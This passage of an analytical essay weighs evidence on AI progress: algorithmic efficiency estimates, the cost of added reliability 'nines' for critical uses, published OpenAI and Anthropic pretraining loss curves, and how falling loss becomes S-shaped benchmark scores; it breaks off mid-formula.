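A better guide than the age of the trend is the rate at which new methods are actually making training cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated this by relating a model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is what a developer gains from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They measured k within three families of Llama models from Meta, since each family shares one recipe and differs mainly in scale, and the average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. Dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly saving:

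e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

So the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, whereas Ord's calculation used a factor of three. If the sixfold figure applied to loss as well as test scores, his millionfold increase would take about 400 times as much physical computation, instead of 2,200 times.

The same numbers suggest that better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total rise of 0.55. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess for this share, perhaps 60% or 80%.

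The yearly saving in computation could be anywhere from none (a factor of 1) to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family k is taken from. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the training figures for these models leave out the stronger model's computation. They also had to assume that a new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale.

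Some estimates are higher because they measure how quickly developers cut the computation needed to match a level of performance already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts this reduction at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that a few inefficient models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Matching an inefficient model with far less computation is easy, and it provides little evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

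Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead of fitting trends to past results. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient.

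If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At sixfold a year, it would have been almost 47,000-fold. The experiment left out much of what leading laboratories do, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any secret methods. Patel and Han also warn against generalising from small models, which have little capacity and so benefit more from carefully chosen text. They think the main value of better model design has been to make large-scale training possible by keeping runs stable and within memory limits, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

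If most of the gain came from better selection of web text, improvement may run out, because developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so well. Synthetic data might then sustain it. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it won't, but they did not test this.

Scale probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier finding that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from older designs, improved efficiency less than tenfold. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold because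 the improvements overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they increased the scale. The transformer had replaced the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated such results to reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data.

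This partly supports the picture of successive curves, because a couple of large innovations produced most of the gain in efficiency. But it also means that better methods and more computation aren't separate sources of progress, since part of the measured gain appeared only because computing budgets were growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect distorts AI companies' internal figures only slightly. He guesses that they compare new methods with old ones every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much. In his hypothetical example, a method that appears to reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3 at the new scale would still reduce it by a factor of 2.5 at the old one. The companies could settle the question by publishing their measurements at both scales.

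### Smaller training runs, larger research budgets

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, provided some of the best evidence for continued progress. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records.

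That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, from 2023. At fourfold growth a year, a 2026 model would have used about 64 times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier with training runs less than a tenth as large as that trend implies, which suggests that progress does not come only from larger runs.

The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. But as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply there, the statement, which is qualified by "most", leaves room for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, to have used more than 10^26.

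The figure also covers only the training of each finished model. Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

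A developer can thus hold down the size of each training run and still pay steeply rising costs to discover the next improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Under this formula, four times the research computation with the same labour makes progress only 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, the search for new methods also has diminishing returns. AI that does research would add to the labour term. The optimists' case depends on labour or the budget continuing to grow, so that the next S-curve begins before the current one levels off.

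## Two views on whether steady error reduction is enough for critical uses

Someone who expects models to keep improving for decades may still not trust one to land an aircraft. In critical work, where a single failure can be disastrous, a model must fail no more often than the job can tolerate. Engineers count reliability in nines. A 99% success rate is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine means a tenfold cut in failures. Pessimists think that models need too many more nines, that adding them would be too expensive, or that a particularly difficult kind of error prevents models from reaching them. Optimists think the pessimists have set the wrong reliability requirement.

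### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 made Karpathy think the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he said the work was still not finished.

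He expects the same wherever failure does too much harm, including in serious software, where one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people.

Karpathy's remark implies faster progress than a scaling law does, even though it sounds gloomy. If every nine takes the same work, failures fall exponentially as the work accumulates, whereas under a power law every nine multiplies the total work required. Tesla's pace, roughly a nine every two years, would be good news in many fields. Karpathy's point counts most against people who infer a finished product from a demonstration, because when a system is at 90% and needs five nines, only a fifth of the work is done.

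Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, and that current models already have both. Putting AI into a new field might therefore be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still had many gaps. But he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, and he called himself an optimist who thought the problems were tractable.

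### What a nine costs

Suppose that the failure rate on some task, E, falls as a power of computation, C:

E = k / C^a

where k is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. To cut E tenfold, a developer must multiply C by 10^(1/a). With a = 0.3 that is about 2,150 times the computation, and with a = 0.1 it is ten billion times. The next nine multiplies the computation by the same factor again.

Better methods reduce the bill. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a developer's physical computation stayed constant, one nine would take

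ln(10^(1/a)) / ln(6)

years, which is about 4 years with the larger exponent and 13 with the smaller.

Growing budgets would shorten the wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year. Multiplying the two gives 10- to 30-fold annual growth in effective computation.

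| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years per nine if a = 0.3 | Years per nine if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low estimate of efficiency, constant budget) | 11.1 | 33.2 |
| 6× (central estimate of efficiency, constant budget) | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| 10× (low estimate of efficiency, growing budget) | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 30× (high estimate of efficiency, growing budget) | 2.3 | 6.8 |

Going from one failure in 100 to one in a billion requires seven more nines of reliability. If scale grows sixfold a year, this would take 30 years with the larger exponent and 90 with the smaller. This arithmetic underlies Coveney and Succi's claim that scaling cannot bring models up to scientific standards.

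The exponents here are illustrative, and neither comes from counting failures on a critical task. Coveney and Succi's 0.1 describes the loss, and 0.3 only shows how much a steeper law would help. The rule also assumes a fixed method. The calculation counts new methods only as reducing the computation needed, so it excludes the possibility that they make the law steeper or remove a whole class of errors at once. Ho and colleagues estimated that reduction from benchmark scores, and their estimate may not apply to rare failures.

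### Success half the time

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that models can complete. The result, around 16 hours at a 50% success rate, alarmed many people online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". METR's chart for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values, and there are no data for 95% or 99%.

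He also doubts that the gains came mainly from larger models. He credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, conventional programs such as code interpreters and automatic checkers that work alongside the model. These help most in coding and mathematics, where a program can test an answer, so he expects less from them where no such test exists.

Marcus guessed that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. He also expected no meaningful improvement on physical jobs and concluded that AI would fully replace only a small number of human jobs for now.

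METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring script, even a perfect agent may score only 99%. One of the main contributors to the measurements, writing for METR (2026), also warned that many people overstate the precision of the horizons already published.

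*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that even "80% success" can mean two things. METR's number roughly describes a task of average difficulty for its length. The expected success rate on a task picked at random is lower, because very hard tasks pull the average down more than easy ones push it up. The essay estimates that this makes METR's 80% horizons wrong by an order of magnitude, while at 50% the two meanings agree. An operator who can't choose which cases come in needs the figure for random tasks. Marcus is therefore right that the headline trend is little help in judging critical use, though this is no reason to think that high reliability is improving more slowly.

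### Errors that people cannot predict

Engineers can work around a weakness if they know what triggers it. If a driverless car fails on ice, its operator can keep it off icy roads. Some critics think language models don't fail under such easily identified conditions, and that the errors left after years of improvement will be the hardest to anticipate.

IBM's *Large(r) language models* describes a study that tested old and new versions of ChatGPT, Llama and BLOOM on addition, vocabulary, geography and science. The larger, newer models did better on questions that people find hard, but were still far from perfect on questions that people find easy. Users therefore couldn't pick a level of difficulty below which they could trust every answer. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence for this pattern than for today's error rates.

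*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that larger models also "fail more confidently". If so, users would lose hesitation as a warning sign. The paper predicts that five kinds of failure will persist as models grow, including invented facts and poor use of long documents. These failures could still become less common, however, and a safety engineer needs to know how often they occur.

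*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that gives screening mammograms a breast cancer risk score from 1 to 10. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the new one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round, the share did not improve, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. An average over both groups would have hidden the lack of progress on the cancers that screening misses.

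### How low the failure rate must be

Requirements vary widely among critical uses. For airliners, the US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), bases the permitted rate of a failure on its consequences.

| Worst effect of the failure | Average rate per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
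| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) uses the term "extremely improbable" for such a failure, meaning that it is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. If an AI agent made 100 decisions an hour, any of which could be catastrophic, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would allow one wrong decision in 100 billion.

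Outside aviation, many engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protective functions that act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the chance of failure each time they are needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland gives the ranges for these limits.

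| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The lowest level requires only one or two nines of reliability on demand, which may be achievable for models that are far too unreliable to fly a plane. A low failure rate isn't enough to qualify for a level, though, because the standard also sets requirements for redundancy, testing and how engineers manage the design.

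### The bar as current performance

Optimists reply that a model has to beat the people or systems that do the job now, none of which are perfect. The aviation figure was itself based on the existing accident rate. According to the FAA, British regulators working on the certification of Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such accidents combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

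The FAA doesn't set such a number for the crew, because it doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on their errors. Safety analysts can assume that pilots respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the required actions don't overload them. A model that took over part of the crew's job might therefore have to meet a numerical standard that doesn't apply to pilots.

Medicine has better data on people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI determined whether an examination needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas.

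Standard reading found 73.8% of the cancers, missing about one in four, while reading with AI found 80.5%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The main test was whether reading with AI would leave over 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. It left 1.55 per thousand women, against 1.76 with standard reading. The statistical uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI passed. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening, also with two readers, detected a similar share of cancers between 2011 and 2016, about 70% to 72%.

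Two trained people checking each other therefore fall short of a single nine (90%) on this task, and AI support improved care but left it far from perfect. The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it doesn't show that AI could read mammograms alone. People also miss a lot in screening. The argument is much weaker for a model that would replace part of an airliner's flight controls, because the existing system is already extremely reliable.

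The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per unit of time or per unit of work. Patel suggested that a driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go that long without one. But an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time. If it made as many errors per line of code as a human, it could make many more per month.

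### Changes of method and systems around the model

The long waits in the cost calculation apply to developers who rely on scaling alone. Optimists point out that errors have also fallen when developers changed their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites GPT-5, which probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Marcus's remark about symbolic tools also supports this point. If code interpreters and automatic checkers brought much of the recent improvement, the small exponents of pretraining are a poor guide to how fast errors can fall.

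*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* splits the gap between a task's reliability ceiling and perfection into two parts, which helps to show where such methods could work. Extra information can close one part, as when a doctor orders more tests or a model looks up a document. The other part is permanent because the right answer depends on taste or on the reader, as in creative writing. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code have no gap.

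A tumour is either there or not, so on this theory better information can raise the limit on screening accuracy. A tumour that doesn't show on a mammogram is as hard for a radiologist to find as it is for a program. That might be why the newer screening program did no better on interval cancers. If so, a second kind of scan would help more than a larger model.

Finally, a system can be safe without relying on every output of the model being correct. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two faults. One is a hidden fault that is present at most a thousandth of the time, and the other is a component failure that occurs once in a million flight hours. Together they meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours, although neither part meets it alone. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. With AI, the second safeguard is often a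 person. Karpathy noted that driverless cars have remote operators, though he didn't know how much they do. A commenter on Marcus's essay observed that even a 50% success rate is transformative for a developer who reviews everything before release, but would be disastrous if the output went straight to customers.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

- **How steeply do failures fall with computation on a fixed critical task?** If the exponent is near 0.1, scale alone will not reach the strict bars. If it is near 1, each nine costs only ten times the last.
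- **Does success at 99% and above improve as fast as success at 50%?** METR expects a similar trend, and Marcus thinks nobody has the evidence.
- **Can operators tell beforehand which cases a model will get wrong?** If so, they can send those cases to people. If the errors are scattered among easy cases, they would have to check everything.
- **How often do the people or machines now doing the job fail on the same cases?** The count should weight each failure by the harm it does and allow for the volume of work.
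- **Do a model and its safeguards fail on the same cases?** Independent failures would let engineers build a strict system from mediocre parts, and shared ones would not.
- **Can anyone demonstrate the required failure rate before deployment?** Without that, even a model that meets the bar might give regulators no good reason to approve it.

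## Whether pretraining loss is still falling

For about two years, people argued over whether pretraining had stalled without seeing the models' losses, because the leading laboratories rarely publish them. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models as they stand after pretraining), going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve twelve days later. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on common limits based partly on loss.

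Pretraining loss is still falling at both companies, and it fell faster in 2026 than before. At OpenAI it had barely changed for most of the previous three years, and people disagree about what ended that plateau.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, which helps explain why these losses are so far below Chinchilla's 1.94. The last column gives the probability that a model with that loss typically assigns to the right token.

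| OpenAI model | Released | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 0.902 to 0.904 | about 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model behind recent results in mathematics | (date not given) | about 0.76 | 47% |

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the first two values and the last. The others are in Anthropic's reply, as relayed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

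Don't Worry About the Vase uses OpenAI's chart to compare the pretraining losses of several GPT models. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss than all of them, and an unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

### METR's two lines

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026, where the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model, which would probably have made the second line steeper.

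METR has since updated the post. The ratio is now about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio varies this much because it is the later slope divided by the earlier one, which is very small. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 gives about ten.

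GPT-3.5 strongly affects the earlier slope. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. A line that started at GPT-4 would be flatter, and the ratio would be higher. The later slope is also uncertain, since it depends on nine months of releases. But every reasonable fit still shows a break, because OpenAI's loss fell by more than 0.1 in 2026 after barely changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

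Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would typically give the right token a probability of one half. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent pace, or in a little over three years at the earlier one.

### The flat years

Part of the flat stretch probably comes from plotting the same pretraining several times. The best guess in AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of a few base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. The losses of o1 and o3 are almost identical to GPT-4o's, which is what we would expect if OpenAI made them by training GPT-4o further. If it did, o1 and o3 add points to the flat stretch but aren't new attempts at better pretraining.

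OpenAI also seems to have had trouble with larger pretraining runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. This fits the press reports of late 2024, which were right that something had slowed. But those reports were a poor guide to the models' overall progress, because OpenAI and others were getting large gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The speed-up in Epoch AI's capability index came in the middle of those two years, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

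GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of scale in those years. Its loss was 0.034 below GPT-4's, less than half the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It was still more capable than GPT-4o, scoring 137 to GPT-4o's 127 on AECI, the capability index in Anthropic's reply. But o3 scored 149 with the same loss as GPT-4o, so reinforcement learning turned out to be a better use of resources.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 fell short of a scaling law, because OpenAI's chart doesn't give the training computation. If it was ten times GPT-4's, the case Gwern considered in 2024, the 2020 power law predicts a loss 11% lower than GPT-4's. The 2022 formula, which includes a floor that loss can't go below, predicts a cut of only about 2% from GPT-4's scale. The actual cut was 3.7%, so GPT-4.5 fell far short of the older law's prediction but did slightly better than the newer one's.

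This comparison is rough because the floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, and two years of better methods should have lowered the loss even without more computation. Still, a model can disappoint its makers even when its loss is about what the better of the two formulas predicts, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that scaling had stopped working as forecast.

### Why the loss dropped in 2026

According to gw, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied a backlog of research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its pretraining had been using. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time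 to scale up at least once more. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The size of the total drop supports this explanation. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 by November 2026, the average fall is 0.04 a year, about a quarter of METR's recent slope. If the floor for this text is 0.65, just under the range that Pachocki expects OpenAI to enter, the reducible part has shrunk from 0.26 to 0.11. In the 2022 formula, ten times the computation removes about 29% of the reducible part, so the drop would take roughly 300 times GPT-4's effective computation. Even at the International AI Safety Report's low estimate of tenfold growth a year, effective computation would grow a thousandfold in three years.

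The floor is a guess, and a lower one would reduce the requirement. If the estimate is roughly right, though, OpenAI's overall progress since GPT-4 is unremarkable, and the flat years need more explanation than the drop. If the drop is a catch-up, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

**Better methods.** Researchers may now be finding better methods faster. Catching up also involves better methods, but ones that OpenAI found at the usual rate and applied late. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows that large gains were available. Magic, a small company, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation by making tens of changes to model design, training objective, data and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones, which may be why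 small-scale experiments like those of Patel and Han find slower progress. Magic's results don't show when OpenAI made its improvements.

**AI help with research.** If models now speed up the work of improving models, the fast slope could continue or get steeper. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could do much of the work of improving training data, because they can try a mix of data, train on it and measure the result. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining might come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says this forecast includes contributions from AI itself, but the forecast doesn't establish that AI caused the drop in 2026.

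The best outside look at the question concerns a different company, Anthropic. Evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw a good deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of what they found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have little evidence on this question.

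Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI measures its loss on code, and that recent models train with more focus on code. The loss could then fall on this test without falling nearly as much on other text. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and his main result barely changed with the kind of text.

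That makes a drop confined to code less likely but doesn't rule one out at OpenAI. A strong correlation across 19 models from several developers could still hold if one developer changed its data mix in early 2026. Raschka lists the share of code in training data among the ordinary choices that produce pretraining gains.

Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be a measurement artefact. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict.

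If GPT-4o's tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code than GPT-4's, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. Failing to correct for that difference would hide an improvement larger than the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the tokenizer change could partly explain why the early part of the stretch looks flat. It can't explain the drop in 2026, almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

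The other possible cause is the test set, which OpenAI admits is small. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together and leave the differences between models mostly intact. An unrepresentative sample is a more serious problem, because it might contain the kind of code on which the newest models improved most. The blog's author doubts that an artefact explains the shape, and I think that is right, given how large the drop is.

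Another reason for doubt is that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026, although a real jump in pretraining ought to make models more capable. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores without changing the loss. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from longer answers in the flat years and more from pretraining afterwards, which would give a fairly steady rise in capability throughout. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

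I find catching up, together with better methods, the most convincing of these explanations. It accounts for both the flat stretch and the drop without any change in the pace of research. But the evidence for it is mostly timing, and it doesn't rule out some help from AI.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR's updated post, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling before 2026, though not steadily. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had about the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

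If pretraining itself had stopped producing gains around 2024, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses should have flattened. Anthropic's kept falling, which suggests that OpenAI's plateau came from its own choices and difficulties rather than from a general limit of pretraining. But losses fell faster at both companies in 2026, which suggests a shared cause, such as more chips or better methods spreading between laboratories. Neither inference is strong, because there are only two companies and one of them shows only a faint bend.

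The two curves don't show which company is ahead, because each company measured its loss on its own code. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared. Even comparing slopes takes some care, because the same improvement in a model can lower loss more on one text than on another. The dates at which the curves bend are safer to compare than how steep they are.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. A laboratory could change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the format of the test, or it could put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. These worries apply less to the figures already published, because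 no limit was in force when the companies trained the models. They would apply much more to later figures if the companies adopted one.

### What would settle the point

OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts have dates on the horizontal axis rather than training computation, so they can't be used to test a scaling law. A useful chart would plot loss against training computation, with every laboratory measuring loss on the same text, which none of them had trained on. Loss would be measured in bits per byte, which is the total penalty for a text in bits divided by its length in bytes, so that the result doesn't depend on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into.

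Magic has published charts of this kind for its own models and some open-weight ones. Its code test uses its own codebase and private code it acquired from other startups. It also tested the models on recent, little-cited research papers and on worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Magic removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, to keep out material its model had seen. The labels e21 to e24 in the table give the order of magnitude of the number of operations used to train each Magic model.

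| Loss in bits per byte | Magic e21 | Magic e22 | Magic e23 | Magic e24 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 |

Loss fell at every step on all three kinds of text. The last step reduced it less than half as much as the one before, which may be a sign of flattening. Alternatively, the last increase in computation may have been smaller, since the runs are labelled only by order of magnitude and the steps between them could be quite unequal. Deciding between these explanations would require the exact amount of computation used in each run.

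The result also depends on the text used to measure loss. Magic estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro used 48 times as much computation as Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss on code, and 127 times as much on mathematical reasoning. Magic produced these figures about its own product, although an outside firm, Fireworks, helped check the measurements of the open models. A shared test would need several kinds of text and someone other than the developers to run it.

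Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic published such figures for several models from each of two successive training recipes. If the larger models improved less than their recipe's fitted curve predicts, pretraining would be running out in the sense that Gwern said would be news. OpenAI's 2026 models would lie further along the same curve as its old ones if the company had mostly caught up on scale, and on a lower curve if it had better methods.

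## What flat task scores show

It is hard to tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do, so people who argue about a plateau usually cite benchmark scores. A score may stop rising because models have stopped improving, but it can also stop because it is close to 100% or because the test contains mistakes.

### How a falling loss becomes an S-curve

Suppose a question has only one acceptable answer, which is 20 tokens long, and the model writes one token at a time. The chance that it gets every token right is

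chance of a correct answer = e^(−20 × loss)

where the loss is the average penalty on those 20 tokens. At a loss of 0.2, the model typically gives each right token a probability of 82%, but it completes the whole answer correctly only 2% of the time. In the table, the loss halves with every row.

| Loss per token | Correct answers | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | |
| 0.1 | 14% | 12 points |
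| 0.05 | 37% | 23 points |
| 0.025 | 61% | 24 points |
| 0.0125 | 78% | 17 points |
| 0.0063 | 88% | 10 points |
| 0.0031 | 94% | 6 points |
| 0.0016 | 97% | 3 points |

The model improves by the same proportion at every step, but its score follows an S-curve. The curve is steepest at a score of 37%, so the gains start to shrink while the model still fails most of the questions. The last two steps add only 6 and 3 points, which would look like a plateau on a chart, although each halves the number of wrong answers.

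Real models show a similar shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the scores of models that they had trained themselves with

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

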